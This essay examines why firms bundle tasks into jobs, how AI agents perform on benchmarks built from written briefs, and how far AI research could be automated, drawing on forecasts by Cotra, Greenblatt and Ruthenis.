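*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models why firms often give several tasks to one worker instead of hiring a specialist for each. In the model, a job's wage bill is the total skill it demands multiplied by the total time it takes. Suppose drafting contracts takes two hours a day and a skill that costs $60 an hour, while filing them takes six hours and a skill that costs $20 an hour. One person who does both costs $80 an hour for eight hours, or $640 a day. Two specialists cost $120 each, or $240 in total. Splitting the job saves the firm $400 a day in wages, so it is worthwhile unless passing the work between the specialists costs more than that.

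Adding the pay for both skills probably overstates the saving, since few lawyers earn extra for being able to file. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. One person would then cost $480, and splitting the job would save $240 before the cost of handovers. Handovers have a cost in his model because each worker who receives a task has to reconstruct the work that came before it, which is much the same as catch-up time.

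This means AI can change jobs without automating anything. If passing contracts to a clerk costs $300 a day, the firm in the example keeps drafting and filing in one job. If AI summaries cut that cost to $100, the firm hires the clerk, but people still do all the drafting and filing.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to AI that can do one of a job's two tasks. The AI can either help a person who still does both, or do its task alone and leave the person with the other. The paper calls the bundle weak if the tasks are easy to separate, in which case AI takes one and the job shrinks. In a strong bundle, AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them, and the worker keeps a larger share of what customers pay.

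Garicano gives three reasons for strong bundles in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

- Nobody can predict which task a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may reveal a much harder problem with the account, and switching between AI and a person in the middle of the call is expensive.
- Doing one task improves another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
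- Nobody can tell whose work caused a bad result. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients and regulators still want someone to hold responsible.

The working paper also mentions tasks that need shared context, according to CIO's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* (2026). This is the reason closest to familiarity-dependence. The signer's liability is different because it can keep a job from being unbundled even if a newcomer could learn the whole case in ten minutes.

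In a weak bundle, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI takes over half the work. If customers then buy twice as much, firms need as many people as before to do the other half. If customers buy only 20% more, firms need 40% fewer people.

When AI takes over part of a job, the effect on pay depends on which part is left. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* explains that when AI takes the part that required expertise, more people can do the rest, so wages fall, but if it takes the easy part, an expert may earn more. Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* adds that the remaining tasks become more important, so two people in the same job can fare differently if one is much better at those tasks.

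Travel agents lost the easy part of their work when customers began booking online. Employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000, but agents' average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. Garicano thinks the remaining agents earn more because they kept the harder work, such as planning complicated trips, but agents' average earnings would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

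Garicano's other example is accounting. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the chance that computers would automate accountants and auditors at 94%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6%. He calls the accountant's bundle strong and the clerk's weak. This risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to call a bundle strong after seeing that the job survived. The model can't predict anything without a separate measure of how much would be lost by splitting a job. Garicano said in a July 2026 talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

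A strong bundle may also protect only the senior person. Gans shows that a top job can survive while AI eliminates the junior role that used to do the automated task. This fits reports from personnel managers, cited by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, that AI mainly leads employers to merge roles and hire fewer people. Total employment may hardly change at first. Humlum and Vestergaard, quoted in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, found that Danish employers had reorganised tasks around chatbots, but could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's agents.

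### What firms already give to outsiders

The loss from splitting a job between workers is hard to observe, but the work firms give to outsiders offers some evidence. A temp from an agency can run a reception desk after an hour's introduction. A payroll supplier can pay a company's staff without knowing any of them. Nurses and control-room operators also hand over their work to colleagues several times a day.

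Shift work shows that people can take over a task partway through, but a freelance contract shows only that a stranger can start from a written brief. A freelancer designing a logo may be hard to replace halfway. Freelance jobs are also short. The freelancers recruited for *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) on the freelance marketplace Upwork had worked an average of 2,341 hours across 89 jobs, or about 26 hours per job. Jobs this short provide little evidence about whether outsiders could do work that takes months.

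Freelance work should be among the first to go to AI, because clients already write down what a stranger needs to know to do it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT to what clients request on Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the answer. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories of work followed the pattern one would expect if people were using ChatGPT instead of freelancers. Among these, categories that were relatively common in ChatGPT, such as content writing, lost share on Upwork, and the rest, such as video and animation, gained share.

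The other 20 categories did not follow the pattern, and we cannot tell from a change in share why a client stopped hiring. Still, clients brief strangers for both writing and video, so ease of handover cannot explain why one declined and the other grew. The more likely reason seems to be that ChatGPT could already write a decent blog post but could not produce a finished video.

AI may also broaden some freelance jobs. Chin and colleagues found that projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. AI projects also more often combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before. One person might now make AI-generated video, edit it and add motion graphics, which avoids handovers between specialists. But the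 number of tasks per project was only slightly higher, at 3.35 compared with 3.19.

Whether a firm outsources a job can be a misleading guide to whether the job can be handed over without loss. A firm may keep a transferable job in-house because it involves approving payments, and the firm wants someone it knows and can dismiss. Firms also outsource jobs that are hard to transfer. The law in many countries requires a company's auditors to come from outside, although they may need weeks to understand the business. Some outside lawyers have served the same client for decades and know it better than most of its staff, so a new law firm could not easily replace them.

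Trust and liability may also limit the use of AI agents more than the use of human contractors. Garicano points out that a client can sue a person or refuse to hire them again, whereas an agent has no reputation or money to lose. He also thinks somebody must have the authority to settle questions that nobody foresaw when writing the contract, such as whether the electrician or the plumber gets access to a wall first. People accept such decisions partly because they can hold whoever makes them to account. Suppliers could remove part of this obstacle by accepting liability for their agents. Until this is common, firms may keep paying people for some tasks that agents could do.

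### Tests built from written briefs

Two benchmarks test AI on work that a stranger can do from a brief. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. These occupations have the highest total pay among those done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast.

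Professionals compared AI models' work with another expert's on 220 tasks, without being told which was which. The tasks took experts about seven hours on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the professionals rated its work at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers, including animations, floor plans and games. The final set had 240 projects, which took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Each agent received the original brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

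These launch scores from October 2025 are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because models have improved a lot since. The gap between the scores is still informative. The AI had the information it needed in both benchmarks, so missing context can't be the main reason that one score was 19 times the other. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many Remote Labor Index tasks involve design, sound or video. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. An agent can therefore lack the skill to do a job even when the job can be handed over without loss.

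High scores would not show that AI can do jobs that depend heavily on context, because both benchmarks exclude much of that work. GDPval omits tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people, and the Remote Labor Index omits projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The graders also come from outside the firm, so they can check a sales plan against the brief but cannot know whether the client rejected the same plan last year.

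To test how much the briefs helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This was a fairly mild test, because the agent still had the reference files, whereas in an office the missing fact may be something only a colleague knows.

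### When writing down the context pays

The professionals who wrote the GDPval briefs did work that an employer would have to pay for. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much an expert would save by letting a model try each task first, then reviewing the result and doing the task personally if it was not good enough:

cost with AI = model's cost + review cost + (chance of failure × cost of doing the task)

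An expert's own work cost $361 per task on average, and reviewing the model's work cost $86. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task and beat the expert 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the average total is about $307, a saving of $54. That pays for one hour of the expert's time, so spending more than an hour writing the brief would lose money. If the model's work were good enough 80% of the time, the expert could spend nearly four hours on the brief before losing money.

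Notes become much more worthwhile if they serve many tasks. Suppose that Alice settles disputes with suppliers, each of which takes her four hours at $50 an hour. An agent costs $5 per dispute, and she needs an hour to review its work. Without her knowledge of the suppliers, the agent succeeds only 20% of the time, so using it costs $215 per dispute, compared with $200 for Alice alone. (These numbers are invented.)

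Alice then spends 60 hours, or $3,000, writing down how each supplier behaves and why she settled past disputes as she did. If the agent now succeeds 80% of the time, a dispute costs $95, which saves $105. The firm recovers its $3,000 after 29 disputes. In general, the number of disputes needed is:

cost of the notes / (chance of success × Alice's cost − agent's cost − review cost)

| Situation | Saving per dispute | Disputes needed |
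|---|---|---|
| As above | $105 | 29 |
| The agent costs $50 | $60 | 50 |
| The agent is free | $110 | 28 |
| Review takes 15 minutes | $142.50 | 22 |
| The agent drafts the notes and Alice corrects them in 20 hours | $105 | 10 |
| The notes miss much of what she knows, so the agent succeeds 40% of the time | $25 | 120 |

Once an agent costs only a few dollars, making it cheaper hardly matters. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives this some support, estimating from usage data that a 10% cut in a task's cost would raise its use by only about 3%. Anthropic calls this analysis preliminary.

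Cheap AI labour matters more because an agent can reread the notes for every dispute. If a firm hired a different temp for each dispute at $30 an hour, three hours of reading the notes and four hours of work would cost $210. That is more than Alice costs, even before she reviews anything. Notes that aren't worth writing for a series of temps can therefore be worth writing for an agent. An agent can also draft the notes from years of old emails, which no firm would pay a person to do for one small job.

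The notes also need upkeep. If this takes Alice two hours a month, a firm with ten disputes a month recovers its money in just over three months. A firm with one dispute a month saves only $5 a month after upkeep and would need 50 years to do so. Work that is rare or changes quickly may stay with the people who know it, even if an agent could learn it from notes.

Even when the notes are worth writing, the firm still needs somebody like Alice. She now spends 1.8 hours per dispute instead of four, including the ones she has to settle herself. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates doing a task from judging the result, because a person may still have to judge the result of a task that AI can do. If the firm dismissed Alice, her replacement would have only her notes to judge the agent's work by, and would probably take longer or miss more mistakes. Alice may also have good reason to leave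 things out of the notes. Garicano observes that people often withhold such knowledge because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position.

### More code, but few more releases

Programmers already have much of their context in writing, and they have adopted AI agents quickly. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. In another analysis, pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request must pass review before it reaches users, so this figure also measures activity more than finished output.

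Time spent on design, review, testing and talking to customers could explain the whole gap, even if every line of code were perfect. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The time per release then falls by 23%, and releases rise by 30%. Missing context may also contribute to the gap, because agents without it may write code that works but does not suit the project, like the code in METR's 2025 trial that passed the tests but that reviewers found unready to use.

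Demand is another possible limit. A company may have no use for a new version every week, and users may not want another app. The flat downloads suggest that some of the extra software had few users, either because people didn't need it or because it wasn't very good. But weak demand for finished programs does not easily explain why so much activity never led to a release. Some of that activity may have been small or repeated changes, which agents make more freely than people do, so the 180% may overstate how much useful code the agents produced.

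Review and missing context are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because reviewers need context too. Hiring more reviewers would help only after they had learned the project. But some checks require less familiarity with it. The reviewers in Sumner's Bun project found serious faults after seeing only the changed code.

Companies could learn more by following the pull requests that never reach a release. If reviewers reject them for breaking unwritten rules or repeating failed ideas, missing context is a likely cause, and better notes should raise the acceptance rate. If good changes wait for weeks and then pass unaltered, the company has too few reviewers. If reviewers accept changes quickly but managers see no reason to publish a new version, neither better notes nor more reviewers would help much.

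## What this means for AI research and transformative AI

AI companies run research projects that last months or years. Whether agents could take over this research depends partly on whether many short sessions can add up to one long project. Forecasters took positions on this question before any agent could do an hour of useful work.

### What early forecasts assumed

In 2020, Cotra wrote a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her biological anchors method, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises, estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford to.

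The answer depends heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. If the model predicts the next word of a text, they can tell almost at once. If it runs a company, they might have to wait months for the profits. The cost of training is then:

total computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

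Training a model on 12-day examples takes about a million times as much computation as training it on the same number of one-second examples. Cotra's central estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, depending on the horizon length. If the computing power a developer could afford doubled every year, the high end of that range would become affordable about 23 years after the low end.

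The effective horizon length describes how late feedback comes in training, so it differs from METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a job takes. A year-long job can have a short effective horizon if trainers can grade every hour of it separately. The low end of Cotra's range of training compute is enough only if the important long tasks divide into pieces that trainers can grade, or if skills learned on short pieces carry over to long tasks. At the high end, a model has to practise long tasks from start to finish. Cotra spread her probability over short, medium and long horizons.

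Today's models learned mostly from predicting the next word and from tasks that a program can score, and they can now do software tasks that take people many hours. This is evidence against the versions of Cotra's forecast that require the most training compute. It is weaker evidence about work whose quality becomes clear only months later, because developers have hardly trained models on such work.

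In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a time limit for humans. A system is a t-AGI if, on most tasks that require thinking, it beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-second AGI, for example, would have to answer trivia questions and recognise objects better than most experts given one second.

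*What is the t-AGI framework?*, a summary of the framework, explains that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because most projects can be divided into parts that take less than a year. This assumption is fairly safe, since a year is long enough for a person to become very familiar with a project. But a one-year AGI would then need either the same familiarity or some way to do without it. The framework also has a version for teams, in which one system has to beat n experts who work together for time t.

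The summary uses METR's seven-month doubling time to estimate how fast t is growing, but METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software jobs, while Ngo's definition of t covers most intellectual work.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the same trend to make a narrower forecast, that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real software work. They thought a tenfold error in their measurements would make little difference, and if task length doubles every seven months, such an error would shift the forecast by only about two years. But this extrapolation treats a month-long task as a longer version of an hour-long one. If the longer task also depends on familiarity, the trend in short tasks might not continue.

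### The dispute of March 2025

The test with Alice and Bob came up in an argument about this question. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis had predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. The commenter who proposed the test also doubted that language models would get there, for a slightly different reason. The reasoning goes roughly like this, with the fourth step filled in from the commenter's examples:

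1. Language models work well with knowledge in their weights, but badly when a step depends on many interlocking facts that exist only in the context window.
2. No step of a transferable task depends on many such facts, since Bob could not take over at that point if it did.
3. Models will therefore probably learn to do transferable tasks, however long they are.
4. Transformative AI would also have to do tasks that are not transferable, such as building a new kind of company or software system.
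5. Models that can do only transferable tasks are therefore not enough for transformative AI.

The commenter stated the conclusion in brackets without arguing for it, so the argument depends heavily on its fourth step. Whether that step is true depends on what counts as transformative. A steam engine could not run a cotton mill by itself, but it still changed the economy. If AI did every transferable task in the economy and people did the rest, the change might still be as large as the industrial revolution.

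The tentative reply is that AI limited to transferable tasks would already speed up AI research significantly. This would contradict the commenter's conclusion only if the faster research found a way around the limit described in the first step, and enough of the work of finding it were transferable.

Not all of it would have to be transferable, though. A commenter on *A Bear Case* asked whether AI would soon "solve" software engineering, by which they meant replacing a really good engineer at a leading AI company. A scientist could then lead a team of AIs instead of engineers. The scientist would remain familiar with the project, like the employee who stays in the payroll example.

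Ruthenis doubted that many real long tasks are as clean as the test requires. He also expected that models would never learn a general method for staying on course, so the length of tasks agents could do would grow only in small steps with training, each requiring much more computing power than the last. The participant who had asked about software engineering thought that practice on many varied tasks would teach models such a method.

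The next year's results favored that participant. By spring 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured had grown from about an hour to at least 16 hours, much more than a slight extension. Developers also used much more computing power, so Ruthenis could still be right about the cost. METR's results are also weak evidence about his other doubt, because METR chose clean, self-contained tasks.

### Managers, workers and the length of a shift

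By 2026, the argument had moved on to how long an agent must be able to work before a project's total length stops mattering. A commenter on Redwood Research's site reasoned that there must be some number of hours, T, such that a coordinating agent could split a project of any length into T-hour pieces. Once agents could work for T hours, the time horizon for well-specified tasks would rise sharply, except where the work needed a lot of computing power. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that most tasks could be split into eight-hour pieces, and found it hard to imagine a week-long problem so entangled that only a person could solve it.

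Cotra described a similar scenario in Planned Obsolescence, in which agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks. Manager agents would spend their working week deciding how to divide a project, and worker agents would carry out the pieces. All of them would keep such good records that no agent needed a lasting understanding of the whole. If that worked, they could keep making progress on a project of any size.

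Cotra thinks dividing a long project among agents probably won't fully work, partly because planning a six-month project might take two months. If the project takes 1,000 hours, planning it takes about 333, so her agents would have to divide the planning too. Suppose that dividing any job takes a third as long as the job. Planning the 333 hours of planning then takes 111 hours, and planning those takes 37, which fits into one shift. The agents spend about 480 hours on planning in all, which is manageable.

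But whoever plans the planning may need to understand nearly as much as the planner does. If each level of planning took 90% as long as the one below, the agents would need 14 further levels before a piece fitted into 80 hours. A 1,000-hour project would then take over 2,600 hours of planning, most of it spent describing work that a person familiar with the project could just do. The scenario therefore depends on whether planning gets easier when an agent plans it in turn, which nobody seems to have measured.

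An AI with a decomposed horizon of one week could match a team whose members each leave after a week. Greenblatt thinks such an AI could speed up AI research a lot, but he is unsure how much important research could be done by putting far more labour into small pieces.

The commenter who had suggested the measure agreed that AI could have large effects this way, perhaps even with the horizons of early 2026, but expected a different route from the usual picture of an AI system gradually taking over a researcher's job. The AI would be weak at learning on the job and good mainly at work close to what it had practised in training. Easily divided tasks would speed up far more than others, and people would stay closely involved for longer. The commenter also thought there would probably be less reason early on to worry about AI systems pursuing their own goals. The commenter still did not expect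 a long wait, since even a cautious extrapolation suggested that in about two to four years AI would outperform people on any project done by computer.

### Which parts of AI research can change hands

Engineering is probably the most transferable part of AI research. It includes writing the code that trains a model, preparing data and making programs run faster. Somebody new to a company's code may break its unwritten rules, but tests and timings reveal many of the mistakes. In July, *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reported results from MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to complete one task that the two organisations think would take a person two to 17 weeks. No AI system could yet do the hardest tasks in the set.

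Running experiments can be handed over as long as the work is routine. A researcher who starts a training run can leave a colleague a note on what the curves should look like and when to restart. The work is harder to hand over when computing power is scarce, because somebody has to judge which runs deserve it. A mistake in a large run can waste weeks and a great deal of money, rather than the minutes lost in a small one. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 used too little computing power in his projects and Opus 4.6 used too much. His agents also wasted time waiting for runs to finish.

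Interpreting results depends more on familiarity. When a new method improves a score by 3%, a newcomer can check the statistics, but Alice may also remember that the score rises by 3% whenever somebody changes the order of the data. Good logs could pass on some of this knowledge, though it is hard to know in advance which oddities to write down. A newcomer is at least less attached to the result, which helped the reviewers in the Bun project.

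Choosing questions is probably the hardest part of research to hand over, for the same reasons that Alice's hunch was hard to pass on. Agents also seem weakest at this, as their failed attempts to design evaluations for METR suggest. Greenblatt thinks AI judgement improves more slowly than other abilities because it comes mainly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, except in areas where developers train it directly. He puts progress from pretraining at perhaps a third to a half of the overall pace.

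Suppose a team spends 50% of its time on engineering, 20% on running experiments, 15% on interpreting results and 15% on choosing questions. (Real teams will differ.) If agents make engineering ten times as fast, the team works 1.8 times as fast overall. If they also make running experiments ten times as fast, the team works 2.7 times as fast. Even if engineering and running experiments took no time, the team would work at most 3.3 times as fast unless interpreting results or choosing questions also became faster.

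Greenblatt expects a bottleneck like this. He thinks only a small part of current AI research is easy to check and needs no new ideas, so agents that excelled only at such work would bring a moderate speed-up, after which other work would limit the companies' progress. However, the calculation assumes that the team keeps doing research the same way. If engineering costs almost nothing, a team can try twenty mediocre ideas instead of spending a month choosing one good one. Greenblatt believes much of today's progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with ordinary judgement could speed it up a lot. People would supply the ideas, and agents might carry out months of work on each.

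### Small steps or new ideas

How much this would achieve depends on whether AI improves mainly through many small steps or a few big ones. A commenter on *A Bear Case* cited a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 innovations, which affected nearly every part of the model and its training. On average, each innovation made training about 14% faster.

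Work like this is easy to hand to someone else. A newcomer needs the current program, one idea and a way to time the result, but doesn't need to know why the previous 20 changes worked. The contest is a somewhat favorable example, because a small model trains quickly and everyone agrees on the score. A company can't test 21 changes to its largest model as cheaply, and some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

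Ruthenis thinks technology advances in jumps. Nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages, and he expects AGI will also need a different approach, which somebody will probably find in the 2030s. Others replied that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, combined several ideas that researchers had already introduced separately, so a jump can turn out to be a series of steps. But somebody still had to see which ideas belonged together, and a crowd of newcomers who each looked for a 14% improvement might have missed the combination.

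### How far agents have got with research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on unpublished research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.8 agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

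We would expect this if engineering is transferable and the rest of research is not, but there are only two cases. The authors had also worked on the questions for much longer than the agents, so they knew things that weren't in any brief. A good researcher from another university might have failed in the same way, and without testing one we can't tell whether the agents lacked judgement or only context. The authors may also have been stricter with answers that differed from their own.

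In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help.

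The implications for automation depend on what kind of help people gave the agent. If someone answered a question such as which dataset to use, better notes could replace the intervention. If a researcher noticed that the agent was pursuing a pointless comparison, the researcher was drawing on familiarity or judgement, and a longer note might not have prevented the problem. OpenAI could learn a lot about handovers by sorting its interventions into these two kinds.

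Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside checks. If the 26% is a share of working time, reducing the time for Claude's part to zero would speed up the whole by only about 35%. Anthropic presumably handed over the easiest work first, and the remaining 74% is likely to depend more on familiarity, so it would be unwise to extend the trend to 100%.

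More encouragingly, a commenter on Redwood Research's site reported that Neel Nanda, who supervises research into how models work internally, had said the researchers he trains already work much faster with AI. But these researchers know their own projects, so this is evidence for teams of AIs led by a scientist, not for AI that does research alone.

### Does a hard proof need one mind for years?

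Mathematics offers a sharper test, because mathematicians have long treated some problems as work for one person who thinks about little else for years. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a $1 million prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A commenter on *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* said the work involved keeping thousands of parallel agents on track. If both accounts are correct, a problem that had defeated individual mathematicians for decades could be divided among many agents.

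Ruthenis accepts the result for the sake of argument but calls it "conceptually stale". He thinks all the mathematics AI has produced so far consists of laborious constructions, which assemble known pieces by known methods. They may be too long and tricky for a person, but they don't teach mathematicians a new way to think. Models managed this enormous construction before they had contributed even a small new concept, which suggests to him that the size of the task is not what holds them back.

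A reply proposed a way to recognise a new concept that amounts to measuring catch-up time. When a great mathematician does original work, other experts need weeks or months to absorb it, because they have to learn new ways of thinking first. The writer did not believe that AI mathematics had this property, since anyone with the right background could understand at once what the model had done. (An exception is a construction that appears without any explanation of where it came from.)

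If that is right, the proofs were easy to divide for the same reason that they are easy to read. At each step, a fresh agent needed only knowledge already in its weights. Success at such work would then be little evidence that agents can solve problems in which the second month depends on concepts produced in the first, as with Byrnes's student of linear algebra. However, many mathematicians would probably have said before September that this problem needed a new idea, and people may revise their opinion of any problem once a machine has solved it.

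### What AI would still have to learn

The views differ mainly in what they think is missing, and each missing ability implies a different pace.

| View | What AI still needs | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|
| Any project can be cut into short pieces | Skill at dividing work and keeping records | A sudden jump once agents can do pieces of the right length |
| Fast engineers are enough for a large speed-up (Greenblatt) | Somewhat better judgement, and sensible use of computing power | Much faster research while people still supply ideas |
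| Divided work has uneven effects (the commenter who replied to Greenblatt) | Training in many more fields | Large gains in some work, and people needed for longer in the rest |
| Important tasks depend on familiarity (the commenter with the test) | Learning from experience that lasts | Slow until somebody finds a way to provide it |
| Important tasks need new concepts (Ruthenis) | The ability to form new concepts | Great economic change, but no runaway progress |

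Researchers disagree about whether lasting learning requires a breakthrough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that real understanding has to be in the weights and that notes cannot replace it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the opposite view and separates having the right information from being more intelligent. Notes and documentation supply the information while a model is in use, and developers use training to make the next model more intelligent. If developers release a new model every few months, a year-long project would benefit from several upgrades. That could be enough for much of AI research, though it would not help an agent that needed the new understanding within a week.

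A participant in the discussion of Ruthenis's post suggested a direct test. A developer would remove everything about general relativity from a model's training material, give the model one textbook on the subject, and then set it research tasks that a competent doctoral student could do. Students regularly learn a subject this way, but the participant expected a language model to fail at setting up the problems. The experiment would be expensive because it requires training a large model just for this test.

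Ruthenis also expects current AI to become superhuman at the kind of AI research people do now. He does not think this will lead to runaway progress, because such research improves models only in ways researchers already know how to improve them. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). One reply to Ruthenis was that AI companies would direct the automated research at the missing abilities, such as continual learning, and have it explore ideas outside the current approach. That would work if the missing abilities can be reached in small, testable steps, but not if finding them takes the kind of thinking the models lack.

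Even so, Ruthenis allows that current AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution. If it does, it would be transformative by the definition used here, even without being able to do familiarity-dependent work or form new concepts. The commenter who doubted in 2025 that transferable tasks would be enough may have meant something stricter by "transformative". If so, part of the dispute was about the definition, and the rest is about whether AI research can continue without people.

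Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated still differ widely. Writing for Redwood Research in spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that this will happen by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do everything from the ideas to the finished code by the end of 2026. She considered this much more likely within three to five years than by the end of 2026, because AI still lagged in research judgement and creativity. But for the first time, she saw no solid trend that ruled it out in the near future.

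Another commenter on Greenblatt's post expected AI labour to matter less than computing power. On this view, each increase in computing power makes certain discoveries easy, and AI helps researchers make them sooner, but it does little for discoveries that would otherwise take 15 years. The commenter thought the next major advance might come in 2028 if it would have come in 2029 without AI, but that AI would bring it forward by a year at most if it would have come in 2035. AI would then speed up its own development mainly by earning money, which AI companies spend on more computing power.
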